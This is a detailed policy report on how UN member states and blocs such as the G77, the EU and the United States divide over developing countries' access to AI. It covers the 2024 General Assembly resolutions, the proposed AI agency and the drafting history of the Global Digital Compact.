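# How UN Member States Divide over Access to AI in General Assembly Resolutions

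## How the General Assembly decides, who the blocs are, and what "access to AI" means

Each of the 193 member states of the United Nations (UN) has one vote in the General Assembly. Since 2024 the Assembly has passed several resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI), and its members agree in principle that developing countries should have access to the technology. They divide over how large a role the UN should have in governing AI, who pays for access and on what terms, and which state sponsors a resolution.

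On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, 78/265, which the United States led and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. A Chinese-led resolution, 78/311, followed on 1 July. Both passed without a vote, but in late November 2026 one of the Assembly's committees approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported.

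### From draft to resolution

A resolution begins with a sponsor, normally a single state, that writes a draft and seeks support from other states. The United Nations' *Action Phase*, part of a guide for students who simulate UN meetings, describes the next steps. States that want to back the draft sign a form and become co-sponsors, which signals stronger support than not objecting. Other delegations can press for changes in informal talks, but only the sponsors can revise the text. Once the draft comes up for decision, any state can propose an amendment, and the whole membership then decides. When a bloc sponsors a draft, its chair usually submits it for all the members.

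When a text goes straight to the plenary, the meeting of the full Assembly, its sponsors normally negotiate first and then submit the best version they could get. A sponsor can also submit a draft before negotiating. If the negotiations fail, it may still ask for a vote on either the original draft or the negotiated version.

Many texts on development go first to the Second Committee, which handles economic and financial matters and includes every member state. The committee then recommends drafts to the plenary. A 2025 United Nations report lists such drafts, starting with one on communications technology. A state can change its position between the two stages, so the committee vote may differ from the plenary vote.

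At either stage, a draft can pass by consensus or by a vote. Consensus is the diplomatic term for adopting a text without a vote, which is possible only if no state requests one. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that consensus requires less than unanimity, because a state may let a text pass despite disliking whole paragraphs and then explain its position. In an extreme case in November 2025, Argentina's delegate dissociated the country from every paragraph that was out of line with its foreign policy and promised to send a list later, according to a United Nations transcript.

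The alternative is a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each state's yes, no or abstention. Most resolutions need only a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no, and abstentions do not count. The Russian draft therefore passed with 79 of 136 votes, or 58 per cent, although those 79 states make up about two fifths of the UN. Questions of peace and security, membership and the budget need a two-thirds majority. If a draft would cost the UN money, the Secretary-General must estimate the expense and the Assembly's budget committee must consider it before the plenary votes. A draft that only urges governments to contribute avoids that step.

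The preference for consensus gives each delegation something close to a veto, because a single objection can block it. Sponsors therefore make concessions to avoid objections. But a state that holds out too long may provoke a vote and lose both the vote and the concessions. Large powers have their own reason to avoid votes, since each member's vote counts equally, however small or poor the member, according to the United Nations guide.

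The same guide for students says that roughly 80 per cent of Assembly resolutions pass by consensus. That figure is out of date for the Second Committee. In 2024 the plenary took recorded votes on eight of the committee's 39 resolutions, a United Nations summary of the meeting shows. In December 2025 it voted on all 41, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Texts of Its Third, Second, Sixth Committees*. The United States seems to be behind much of the change. Its delegate told the December meeting that it negotiated "only where we saw opportunities to advance US priorities". News Arena India's *US voted against 90 pc UN resolutions in 2025* (2026), which relays a Japanese report, says the country opposed nine in ten of the resolutions that passed by vote that year. Even International Coffee Day went to a vote in March 2026, passing by 150 to 1 with one abstention (Swiss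 Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

A recorded vote is no longer a sign of serious dispute in itself. On the day the Second Committee divided over AI, it took recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts. The better sign is how many states vote no, and which ones. The 2025 resolution on communications technology for development drew two votes against in the plenary, from Argentina and the United States, while the Russian AI draft drew 57.

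### Why governments fight over words that do not bind them

Article 10 of the UN Charter empowers the Assembly to "make recommendations". Its resolutions on AI do not bind member states, whatever the margin of the vote, so supporting one does not oblige a government to provide anyone with a data centre.

Governments still argue over single words, mostly for practical reasons. Diplomats call wording that passes by consensus "agreed language", as the advocacy group C-Fam explains in *The Importance of Consensus at the UN*. Many resolutions repeat an earlier year's text with a few changes, so a phrase that a government accepts once tends to come back. Consensus also makes action more likely, since states that did not vote for a recommendation are less likely to carry it out.

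Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning norms that have no legal force but still carry some authority. Argentina's blanket reservation shows that a state can stay silent when a text is adopted and disagree a few minutes later. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law therefore goes too far in equating the absence of opposition with everyone being in favour.

Some resolutions also create institutions. In August 2025 the Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and others. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes the text that created them. Neither body can give orders to a state. They need members, meetings and money, and a later resolution can try to widen or narrow their work.

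### The blocs

The largest negotiating bloc of developing countries is the Group of 77, or G77. Seventy-seven states founded it on 15 June 1964, at the end of the first UN conference on trade and development. It has kept the name but now lists 134 members on its website, or 69 per cent of UN member states. The chair rotates each year among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Uruguay took over from Iraq for 2026.

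In negotiations, the chair's delegation speaks "on behalf of the Group of 77 and China", as Uganda's did in May 2024 on the draft of the Pact for the Future, according to the group's published list of statements. China is named separately because it works with the group without describing itself as a member. A Chinese ambassador called China the group's "closest partner" in a 2018 speech to its Vienna chapter (Wang (2018), *Remarks by H.E. Ambassador Wang Qun at the 20th Anniversary of G77*). It is unclear whether the 134 includes China. The group uses the number for its own membership, but Annalena Baerbock, then President of the Assembly, used it in January 2026 for the group and China together, according to the Malaysian news agency Bernama.

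The G77 chair speaks for 134 governments, and the group takes every decision by consensus. But only 10 to 30 states take an active part, according to Global Observatory's *Can the G77 Be the Voice of a Rising Global South?* (2024), which draws on interviews with delegates. The group has no system for written contributions, so states must be in the room to have a say, and many missions have only a handful of diplomats. Over a decade, China has grown from a silent observer into "something of a 'big brother'". Members still mostly vote together, and on average only about a tenth have gone against the group's majority in any given year.

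The G77 can also win votes. In 2023 the African states secured a resolution to start work on a UN framework for tax cooperation, by 125 votes to 48, against rich countries that wanted the subject to stay with the OECD, their own economic organisation. That dispute was over where states should make the rules, which is also at issue in the AI texts. But only 79 states backed the Russian draft on AI, so at least 55 members of the G77 did not.

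The European Union's 27 members vote separately but speak through the country that holds the EU's rotating presidency (Denmark in late 2025, Ireland in late 2026). Canada also spoke for Australia and New Zealand in the AI debate of November 2026. These countries often take the same side as the United States, but they do not share its general dislike of UN texts. In December 2025 Denmark, speaking for the EU, complained about the loss of consensus on social and human rights resolutions.

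American policy has changed a lot since the United States led the first AI resolution. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation as saying that a late 2025 text on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". Military AI is a separate issue from development, so this is only indirect evidence of the American view on access, but it suggests that the United States objects to the UN as a place for making rules.

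Several states do not fit neatly into these camps. Argentina belongs to the G77 but frequently votes with Washington. In October 2026 it joined the United States and Israel in rejecting a pandemic declaration that 153 countries supported, as The Rio Times' *Argentina Among 3 to Reject UN Pandemic Declaration* (2026) reported. Paraguay was the only country to join the United States in voting against the Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, according to the Associated Press' *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). Mexico left the G77 in the 1990s and decided to rejoin in 2023. Russia belongs to neither the G77 nor the Western groups, so when it sponsors a resolution it has to seek votes country by country.

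### Three senses of access

Cuba's delegate told the Second Committee in November 2026 that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI, using it and setting its rules. These are three separate demands, and calling them all "access" causes much confusion.

Access to the benefits of AI means being able to use AI systems that others have built. A rural clinic has this access if it uses a foreign company's software to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, even if nobody in the country could have written the program.

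Access to the means of making AI covers computing power, data, skills, money and the technology itself. A university gains some of this access when it gets enough time on a cluster of specialised chips to train a model in a local language. UN texts deal with it under "capacity-building", meaning help with skills, institutions and infrastructure, and "technology transfer". According to a Russian state media report (Aleshin, 2026, *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*), Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, appealed to this sense of access when he presented the Russian draft as opposing monopoly by a few states or companies and calling for wider access to technology.

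A say in the rules means taking part when governments negotiate standards and limits. A UN advisory body found that 118 member states, most of them in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) repeats this figure.

The demands require different concessions from the countries that lead in AI. These countries give up little by letting poorer countries use AI products, and their companies may gain customers. Sharing the means of production costs money and affects private property, so rich states insist on "mutually agreed terms", UN wording under which the owner of a technology must accept the conditions. Giving poorer countries a say in the rules reduces the leading countries' control over where decisions are made. One would expect agreement to decline in roughly that order. The demands also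 depend on one another, because a government that cannot pay for travel gains little from a seat in the talks. Zambia abstained in November 2026 because no one had secured the funds for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the second Global Dialogue.

### What texts, statements and votes can reveal

A text that passed without a vote shows what every government was willing to accept on that date, but not how strongly each supported it, although the list of co-sponsors helps indicate this. Statements are better evidence of what a bloc wants, because its negotiators make them before they have to compromise. A G77 statement may still reflect the views of the group's 10 to 30 active members more than those of the rest.

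A recorded vote shows which governments opposed a particular draft from a particular sponsor, but their reasons may have nothing to do with access to AI. Canada described its objections to the Russian draft as mainly procedural, so its "no" cannot count as a vote against sharing AI with poorer countries. Explanations of vote, in which delegations briefly give their reasons, are therefore as important as the totals. A recorded vote may also differ from what a delegation intended. After the committee voted on the communications technology text in November 2025, Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia told the secretariat that they had meant to vote yes, according to a note in the United Nations record.

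### Timeline, June 2023 to December 2026

- 12 June 2023: Secretary-General António Guterres says he would favour an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- 18 July 2023: The Security Council holds a meeting on AI, pictured in GZERO Media's *The UN’s AI resolution*.
- 21 March 2024: The Assembly adopts the US-led resolution 78/265 without a vote.
- 1 July 2024: The Assembly adopts the China-led resolution 78/311 without a vote.
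- 22 September 2024: The Assembly adopts the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the Pact for the Future.
- 26 August 2025: The Assembly creates the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.
- December 2025: The plenary takes recorded votes on all 41 Second Committee resolutions.
- 12 February 2026: The Assembly appoints the Scientific Panel's 40 members over American objections.
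- 28 September 2026: The general debate ends; 128 delegations raised AI, against five four years earlier, in Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026).
- Late November 2026: The Second Committee approves the Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions.
- December 2026: The Russian draft awaits a decision in the plenary.

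## What the two 2024 resolutions promise on access

Both 2024 resolutions deal with access to AI. The American-led resolution of March, 78/265, is the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The Chinese-led resolution of July, 78/311, is its *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The American text contains most of the safeguards, but it is also more specific about computing power. The titles suggest a contrast between an American text about safety and a Chinese text about access. Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) drew much the same contrast, which is only half right because both texts address access.

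### Common ground

In the preamble of a UN resolution, the Assembly gives its reasons, and in the numbered paragraphs it states what it wants governments and others to do. Paragraph 1 of both 2024 resolutions begins with a promise to bridge "the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". The AI divide is the gap in the ability to build, use and benefit from AI. Both resolutions exclude military AI.

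Both resolutions also offer technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms". A company that has trained a medical model can set its own price or refuse to sell, and neither resolution gives a poor country any claim against it. The phrase appears even in the draft that China and 27 developing countries put forward. They may have included it as a concession, but China also has technology of its own to protect. Correa (2024), in *The United Nations Call to Enhance International Cooperation for Capacity-Building*, noted that China leads in generative AI patents.

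| | 78/265 (American-led) | 78/311 (Chinese-led) |
|---|---|---|
| Help for developing countries | Paragraph 4: "calls upon" states to assist, in seven ways | Paragraphs 2 and 5: "encourages" finance, training, joint laboratories |
| Computing power | Paragraph 4(e) | No mention |
| Technology transfer | On mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms |
| Rights and safeguards | Paragraphs 5 and 6: an appeal to stop using some systems, and 17 measures | Paragraphs 3 and 7: respect for rights, action against bias |
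| Business environment | Part of paragraph 9 | Paragraph 6 |
| Role of the UN | Paragraph 13: global consensus on safe AI | Paragraph 12: development cooperation |
| Reporting | Paragraph 10: UN bodies to report on progress and challenges | Paragraph 9: much the same; paragraph 15: a report by the Secretary-General |
| Sponsors | 55 at first, 123 in the end | 28 at first, 143 in the end |

### The American text

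Paragraph 4 is the main passage on access in resolution 78/265. In it, the General Assembly calls upon states, and invites companies and others, to help developing countries move towards "inclusive and equitable access to the benefits" of AI. The Assembly lists seven ways to help, from digital literacy and better connections to more money for research. In item (f), it asks for urgent action on technology transfer, technical assistance and financing.

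Item (e) contains the only reference to computing power in either resolution, and its wording is cautious. The Assembly wants "international innovation-based environments" that would improve the ability of developing countries to "harness data and compute resources". This does not require anyone to supply chips, and a government could claim to have done its part by hosting a workshop on cloud computing. Still, the item goes beyond selling finished products to poorer countries, because it concerns the means of making AI. The preamble also supports developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation" in talks on governance, a phrase that 78/311 repeats word for word. On paper, the American text therefore covers all three senses of access: the benefits of AI, the means of producing it and a say in the rules.

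In paragraph 5, the Assembly calls on all states to avoid or stop using any AI system that cannot be run without breaking international human rights law, or that puts people's rights at undue risk. This is the closest either text comes to a prohibition. But the Assembly does not name any such systems or appoint anyone to decide which ones qualify, so a government that uses AI to watch its citizens can maintain that the paragraph does not cover its system.

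In paragraph 6, the Assembly "encourages" states to take 17 measures, where appropriate and in line with national priorities. In UN usage, "encourages" is weaker than "calls upon". Many of the measures promote safeguards, including testing before release, ways for outsiders to report faults, protection of personal data, labels on AI-generated content, and human oversight of automated decisions that affect people. Others have more to do with development than with safety, such as training data in more languages, open-source systems, and research on how AI will affect jobs in the poorest countries.

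*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal commentary from the American Society of International Law, points out that help for developing countries comes before the safety measures in the resolution. It adds that the resolution sets goals and principles but creates no rules and starts no work on a treaty. The sponsors presented the text as partly about development. In a statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the United States and 54 co-sponsors insisted that the benefits must reach countries "at all levels of development" (EEAS, *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, warned the Assembly about AI-generated content in elections but also described AI as a way to catch up on the UN's development goals (United Nations, *General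 Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*).

### The Chinese text

The most ambitious sentence in 78/311 is in its preamble, where the General Assembly emphasises that member states "should enjoy equal opportunities" in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. Taking part in design and development is much more than buying AI from others. But the same sentence adds the condition of "respecting intellectual property rights", and the numbered paragraphs don't set out what any particular state should do to provide equal opportunities. States could also have equal opportunities without equal means. A country with one small data centre may be as free to train a large model as a country with hundreds, but it is less able to do so.

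The numbered paragraphs are more modest. In paragraph 5 the Assembly encourages developed countries, and developing countries "in a position to do so", to offer training, technical assistance, joint research laboratories and AI capacity-building centres. China presumably counts itself among those developing countries. In paragraph 2 the Assembly encourages more financing, partly through "voluntary cooperative initiatives". It also asks states to weigh the benefits and risks of open-source AI. Correa, who heads the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, considers open models crucial because a country can adapt an existing one instead of building its own.

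Resolution 78/311 does not mention computing power, chips or data centres. The nearest wording is in paragraph 4, which calls for wider "access to infrastructure, knowledge and skills", with the stated aim of digital connectivity. This is a strange gap in a resolution on building AI capacity. The drafters may have avoided calling for computing power because it would have raised the issue of American export controls on advanced chips, but this is a guess.

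In the Chinese text, the Assembly repeats that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide, Speakers in General Assembly Call for*, the UN's account of the meeting, puts that point first. But the text lacks practical safeguards. It contains nothing on testing before release or on labels, and no appeal to stop using any system. Its definition of trustworthy AI follows the American one closely but omits "privacy preserving", and the word "privacy" appears nowhere in the resolution. The usual contrast between the two texts is therefore accurate about safeguards but not about access.

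In paragraph 12 of the Chinese resolution, the Assembly supports "a central and coordinating role" for the UN in international development cooperation, but the paragraph does not mention AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, went further, telling reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The American resolution has the stronger line on governance, acknowledging that the UN system "uniquely contributes" to global consensus on safe AI. Washington would be unlikely to sponsor that line now, since it opposes much of the UN's work on AI.

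### What neither text contains

Neither resolution specifies a sum of money, sets a deadline for any state to provide help, or requires anyone to supply anything. Their future dates concern other matters, such as the 2030 target for the development goals, a 2025 review of progress since a UN summit on the information society (in 78/265) and the session at which the Secretary-General should report (in 78/311). Developing countries pressed for finance in the parallel talks on the Global Digital Compact.

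Export controls and sanctions are also missing. In the preamble of 78/311 the Assembly notes with concern that "actions inconsistent with international law" could hinder AI development and global cooperation. China could take this to mean American sanctions, and the United States could take it to mean hacking or theft. In November 2023 the G77 had brought the Second Committee a more direct draft, on economic measures "as a means of political and economic coercion against developing countries". It passed easily but without consensus, by 132 votes to 8 with 42 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Economic and Financial Committee (Second Committee)*. China needed vaguer wording if it wanted the United States as a sponsor.

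### Two readings of the "business environment"

In paragraph 6 of resolution 78/311, the Assembly wants the international community to create and encourage a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" at every stage of an AI system's life.

Fu used this against the United States on the day of adoption. Ten days earlier, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. ABC News and China Daily both reported that Fu described such measures as sanctions, said they did not fit the principle of an inclusive business environment, and called on Washington to lift them. China Daily also noted as background that the United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Fu's remarks may have covered those controls too, but ABC News gives the investment rule as his target.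 Reading paragraph 6 as a criticism of chip controls therefore goes slightly beyond his reported words.

The alternative is to read the paragraph as ordinary trade language, since non-discrimination is a basic principle of the World Trade Organization. Correa comes close to this view, linking the paragraph to open models without mentioning chips. He is not entirely reliable on the resolution, however, because he also says it calls for common AI standards and protection against cyberattacks, and it calls for neither.

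The American resolution, 78/265, is better evidence. Its paragraph 9 uses nearly the same words, and the United States introduced the resolution more than three months before the Treasury proposed its rule. China took part in the March negotiations and may have asked for the phrase. But the United States accepted it twice, and is unlikely to have done so if it had read the phrase as condemning its own policy.

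China did change the context of the phrase. In the American text, a good business environment is one of several aims of cooperation between governments, companies and others. In the Chinese text, it has its own paragraph, addressed to the "international community", which includes governments that restrict exports. On the wording alone, the trade reading is safer. But because the United States co-sponsored the Chinese text, China could also quote the sentence against Washington, and its ambassador did so within hours.

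### Who sponsored the texts, and how they were negotiated

American officials worked on 78/265 for several months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is*. The United States introduced the draft with 54 co-sponsors, not all of them its allies. They included Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore, South Africa and more than a dozen other members of the G77. Bloomberg News reported that China joined at the last minute, and a United Nations list of later sponsors also includes India, Indonesia and Pakistan. The final total was 123 sponsors, including the United States. Russia and Cuba did not co-sponsor the resolution, but they did not ask for a vote.

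China held four rounds of consultations on its text, according to a Xinhua report in China Daily (2024). The draft the UN General Assembly published on 25 June is worded identically to the resolution it adopted on 1 July, so any cuts came earlier. No earlier version appears to be public, so it is impossible to tell what China gave up. One possibility is stronger language on the UN's role in AI governance, which Fu emphasizes in his account but the resolution barely mentions.

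The first 28 sponsors of the Chinese draft included no Western state. By the time it was adopted, the UN General Assembly listed 143 sponsors, including Russia, the United Kingdom and every EU member except Lithuania. China Daily reported that the United States joined at the last minute. Fu introduced the text on behalf of 18 other countries, five of which (Brazil, Sierra Leone, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Zambia) had been on the first list of sponsors for the American draft. No vote took place, so the more than 140 countries that Xinhua described as "saying yes" were sponsors.

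On the final lists, 104 states sponsored both resolutions. Another 39, including Russia, Cuba and Iran, sponsored only the Chinese text, and 19, including India, Argentina and the Philippines, sponsored only the American one. The states did not divide by wealth. Relations with Beijing probably explain why some did not sponsor the Chinese text. Five of the 19 (Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay) recognised Taiwan, and Lithuania had been in a dispute with China over Taiwan since 2021. Not sponsoring a resolution is also weak evidence of disagreement with it. Mexico, for example, sponsored neither resolution but let both pass.

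### The report that 78/311 requested

In paragraph 15 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the challenges that developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to make recommendations. The report was due at the session that ran from September 2025 to September 2026, and he was to prepare it "within existing resources", meaning without extra money. It is unclear whether he issued a separate report under this paragraph.

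The closest substitute is the UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which responds to a request in the Global Digital Compact but covers much of the same ground. He begins by arguing, as 78/311 does not, that every country needs a minimum of computing power and data storage that both public bodies and companies can use. Without help, he warns, many risk becoming "merely consumers" of AI from elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. He also found that 59 per cent of member states, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024.

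The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with unreliable electricity and hardly any computing power to those that develop their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other AI products are built. In the two lowest tiers, returns are often too low to attract enough private investment. The Secretary-General suggests a small amount of local computing power for these countries, supplemented by cloud services, and expects the money to come from their own revenue, philanthropy or aid. This is a weakness of "mutually agreed terms", since sellers have the least reason to offer affordable terms to the countries that most need the technology.

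Another July 2025 report, the UN Secretary-General's *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025), raises the idea of shared global AI infrastructure modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The report responds to an older resolution on science and technology.

By July 2026, more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a UN-supported network on AI capacity-building, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres also announced that he would soon present recommendations for a Global Fund for AI.

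## What developing countries asked for: the Global Digital Compact and the proposed AI agency

On 12 June 2023, António Guterres told reporters that he would favour an international AI agency "inspired by" the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Several smaller proposals took its place, including the Global Fund for AI that Guterres was still preparing in July 2026. Developing countries had shown little enthusiasm for the agency. They made their main requests in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024.

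### Inspection in exchange for help

IAEA inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material into weapons, and other IAEA staff help states use nuclear technology for energy, farming and medicine. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), calls this a "grand bargain" because states that accept the inspections get technical help in return. About 182 states have signed comprehensive inspection agreements.

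An AI agency on this model would have to share the technology as well as police it, but the bargain would be harder to strike. States that want nuclear help can offer to open their reactors to inspectors. Most of the computing power for advanced AI is in the United States and China, so they would face most of the inspections, and a country with one small data centre would have almost nothing to offer in return for help.

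AI executives had proposed the agency before Guterres did, according to Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023). OpenAI thought such a body could restrict the deployment of AI systems, check compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. When Guterres described his idea to the Security Council on 18 July, he went beyond these inspection tasks. He wanted the body to monitor AI, but also to lend expertise to governments that lacked it and to support joint research on AI for development.

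In the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), none of the 15 members mentioned the IAEA in reply. Only Russia rejected the idea outright, opposing "supranational oversight bodies for AI". Its delegate also complained about unequal access, noting that mobile data cost African users more than three times the global average. The American delegate spoke of voluntary guidelines and of working with companies and civil society, and did not mention a new body.

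China came closest to demanding access. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, called equal access to AI products and services "crucial" for developing countries and accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small clubs" to hold others back. He wanted the UN to have a central coordinating role and said that many of Guterres's proposals deserved study, but did not endorse them.

The six G77 members on the Council did not agree on an agency either. Mozambique favoured a treaty to monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it threatened humanity's existence. It also proposed a digital pact under which advanced countries would share technological knowledge. Brazil considered the General Assembly the best forum, and Ghana also wanted the wider membership to lead. Gabon asked for international rules with control mechanisms, while the United Arab Emirates warned that rigid rules could hold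 back research in emerging economies. Six countries are a small sample of a bloc of 134, and their delegates had less reason to discuss development at a meeting about security.

### What the Advisory Body recommended instead

Guterres set up the Advisory Body in October 2023 and asked it to consider what an AI agency might do and how it might work. Its members were experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society, serving in a personal capacity. In their final report, published on 19 September 2024, they declined to recommend an agency. They concluded from their consultations that no one had yet justified creating a body with powers of verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in "an expensive new organization".

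The members also found the nuclear comparison weak. Nuclear weapons require particular materials, mostly under state control, and are expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI requires nothing comparable that only states control, and its military uses may be cheap and easy to conceal. They noted that an early plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes had not worked as intended. They left open the possibility of an agency if the risks grew, for example if developers were close to building systems nobody could control.

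Instead of an agency, the members proposed a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network of training centres, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small UN office. The network and the fund were the main proposals on access. The fund would pay for shared computing power, data and models for countries that could not get them otherwise. But the members called it "unrealistic" to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggled to acquire. They wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide", which was more modest than the Chinese-led resolution's aim of equal opportunities.

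The finding that 118 states took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives comes from the same report. The shares by region are lopsided:

| UN regional group | States in none of the seven |
|---|---|
| Africa | 48 of 54 |
| Asia-Pacific | 44 of 54 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 25 of 33 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 of 23 |
| Western Europe and others | 0 of 29 |

Seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) took part in all of the sampled initiatives. The choice of initiatives explains some of the gap. The sample includes a statement by the G7, whose members are those seven countries, and principles from the OECD and the G20, which also have limited memberships. It leaves out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and both of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions. The figure is therefore good evidence that rich countries had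 been making AI rules among themselves, but it does not mean that 118 states had no say anywhere.

Guterres has since concentrated on the panel, the dialogue and the fund. China came closest to reviving the proposed agency in July 2025, when it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China presented it as a means of cooperation and sharing, so it resembles the IAEA's assistance to countries more than its inspections. It is unclear whether any government formally proposed inspections at the UN again in 2025 or 2026.

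### The G77's requests

Ambassadors Chola Milambo of Zambia and Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden ran the talks on the Compact and wrote the drafts. Uganda spoke for the G77. The group's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), delivered on 29 February, asked for equal participation by all countries, a "vital leading role" for the UN in AI governance, and training and technology for developing countries. It also asked governments to track whether the promised finance and technology arrived. The group described other AI talks, including those on the American-led resolution, as "preliminary attempts" that should not settle anything in advance.

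The Permanent Mission of Bangladesh to the UN (2024) endorsed the group's statement and added a point of its own, stressing the needs of the least developed countries.

The G77 responded to the first draft on 5 April. It called the AI proposals "a good basis" but objected to conditions on technology transfer. It said the words "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms" went beyond the 2030 Agenda, the UN's development plan, and were "unacceptable". This was a strong reaction to one sentence, since the draft also included an unconditional promise to promote technology transfer. The objection to "mutually agreed terms" was also weak, because the 2030 Agenda itself uses those words about sharing knowledge.

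The G77 also regretted that the draft paid too little attention to unilateral coercive measures (UCMs), the UN term for sanctions that one state imposes without Security Council approval. It asked who would be responsible for the draft's many commitments. Overall, the group wanted resources and influence, but it wanted new bodies only where they filled a gap, because the UN was short of cash.

### How the wording changed

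The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 1 April. Three revisions followed by July, the last of them under a "silence procedure", in which a text goes through unless a state objects by a deadline. The AI section changed considerably:

| | 1 April | 15 May | 26 June | 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Global Fund with a $100 million target | Global Fund, same amount | Global Fund, no amount | "innovative financing options" |
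| Open models | Not in the AI section | Not in the AI section | Access to "open AI models and systems" | Unchanged |
| Scientific Panel | Reports every six months | Reports, no interval | Annual reports; "balanced geographic representation" | No interval; geographic balance kept |
| Global Dialogue | Annual; civil society, companies and government experts | "International Contact Group" of government experts | Annual; "brings together Member States" | "governments and all relevant stakeholders" |
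| UN role | "central" | "vital" | "critical" | "important" |

The G77 lost the most on finance. In April, the United Nations' draft asked the Secretary-General to set up a fund for data, training and computing power, to launch in 2025 with $100 million in voluntary contributions. The May version kept the amount. The June draft dropped it, a change that Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* described as "lighter language". In July, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024) dropped the fund itself and only invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options. The same paragraph encouraged investment "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", whereas the June draft had listed public and private money together.

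The adopted Compact changed the options to "innovative voluntary financing options". Governments also asked Guterres to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendations, which kept a fund under consideration. In February the G77 had hoped that the Advisory Body's final report would inform the Compact, but the report came out three days before adoption, too late for negotiators to use as leverage.

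The drafts do not show who asked for each cut. Rich governments had an obvious motive, since they would have been the most likely donors. The G77's own caution about new bodies may have made the fund easier to drop, although an entirely voluntary fund would have drawn little from the UN's regular budget.

**Technology transfer.** The group won a small concession. The adopted Compact omits the word "voluntary" when it refers to the transfer of digital technologies to developing countries. This makes little difference in practice, because the transfer is still "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner must agree.

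The language on open models and computing power grew stronger during the negotiations. In June the negotiators added partnerships to increase access to "open AI models and systems, open training data and compute", and the passage survived into the adopted Compact. They also promised to promote "affordable compute resources" through cooperation between countries. But the fund that might have paid for computing resources was disappearing from the text as the language on them became more specific.

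**The Scientific Panel.** Under the April draft, the panel would report every six months and issue early warnings where necessary. The adopted text, which ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity* reproduces, describes a "multidisciplinary Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with balanced geographic representation". Geographic balance first appeared in the United Nations draft of June. It matters to countries with few well-known AI laboratories, since a panel chosen on reputation alone would come largely from a handful of states.

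The April version of the Global Dialogue gave a prominent place to government AI safety institutes, which very few countries had. The May version would have brought together officials responsible for AI safety and governance. Both formats favoured governments with specialist staff. The adopted text provides for a dialogue of "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", which admits every state but also companies, whose representatives may be better prepared than a small country's diplomats.

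The G77 got what it wanted on participation more broadly. The May draft called for "full and equal participation of all countries", and the June draft strengthened this to equal representation, "especially" for developing countries. The group had less success in seeking a leading role for the UN, as the adjectives in the table show, although the July draft added that the UN would help in "shaping" AI governance.

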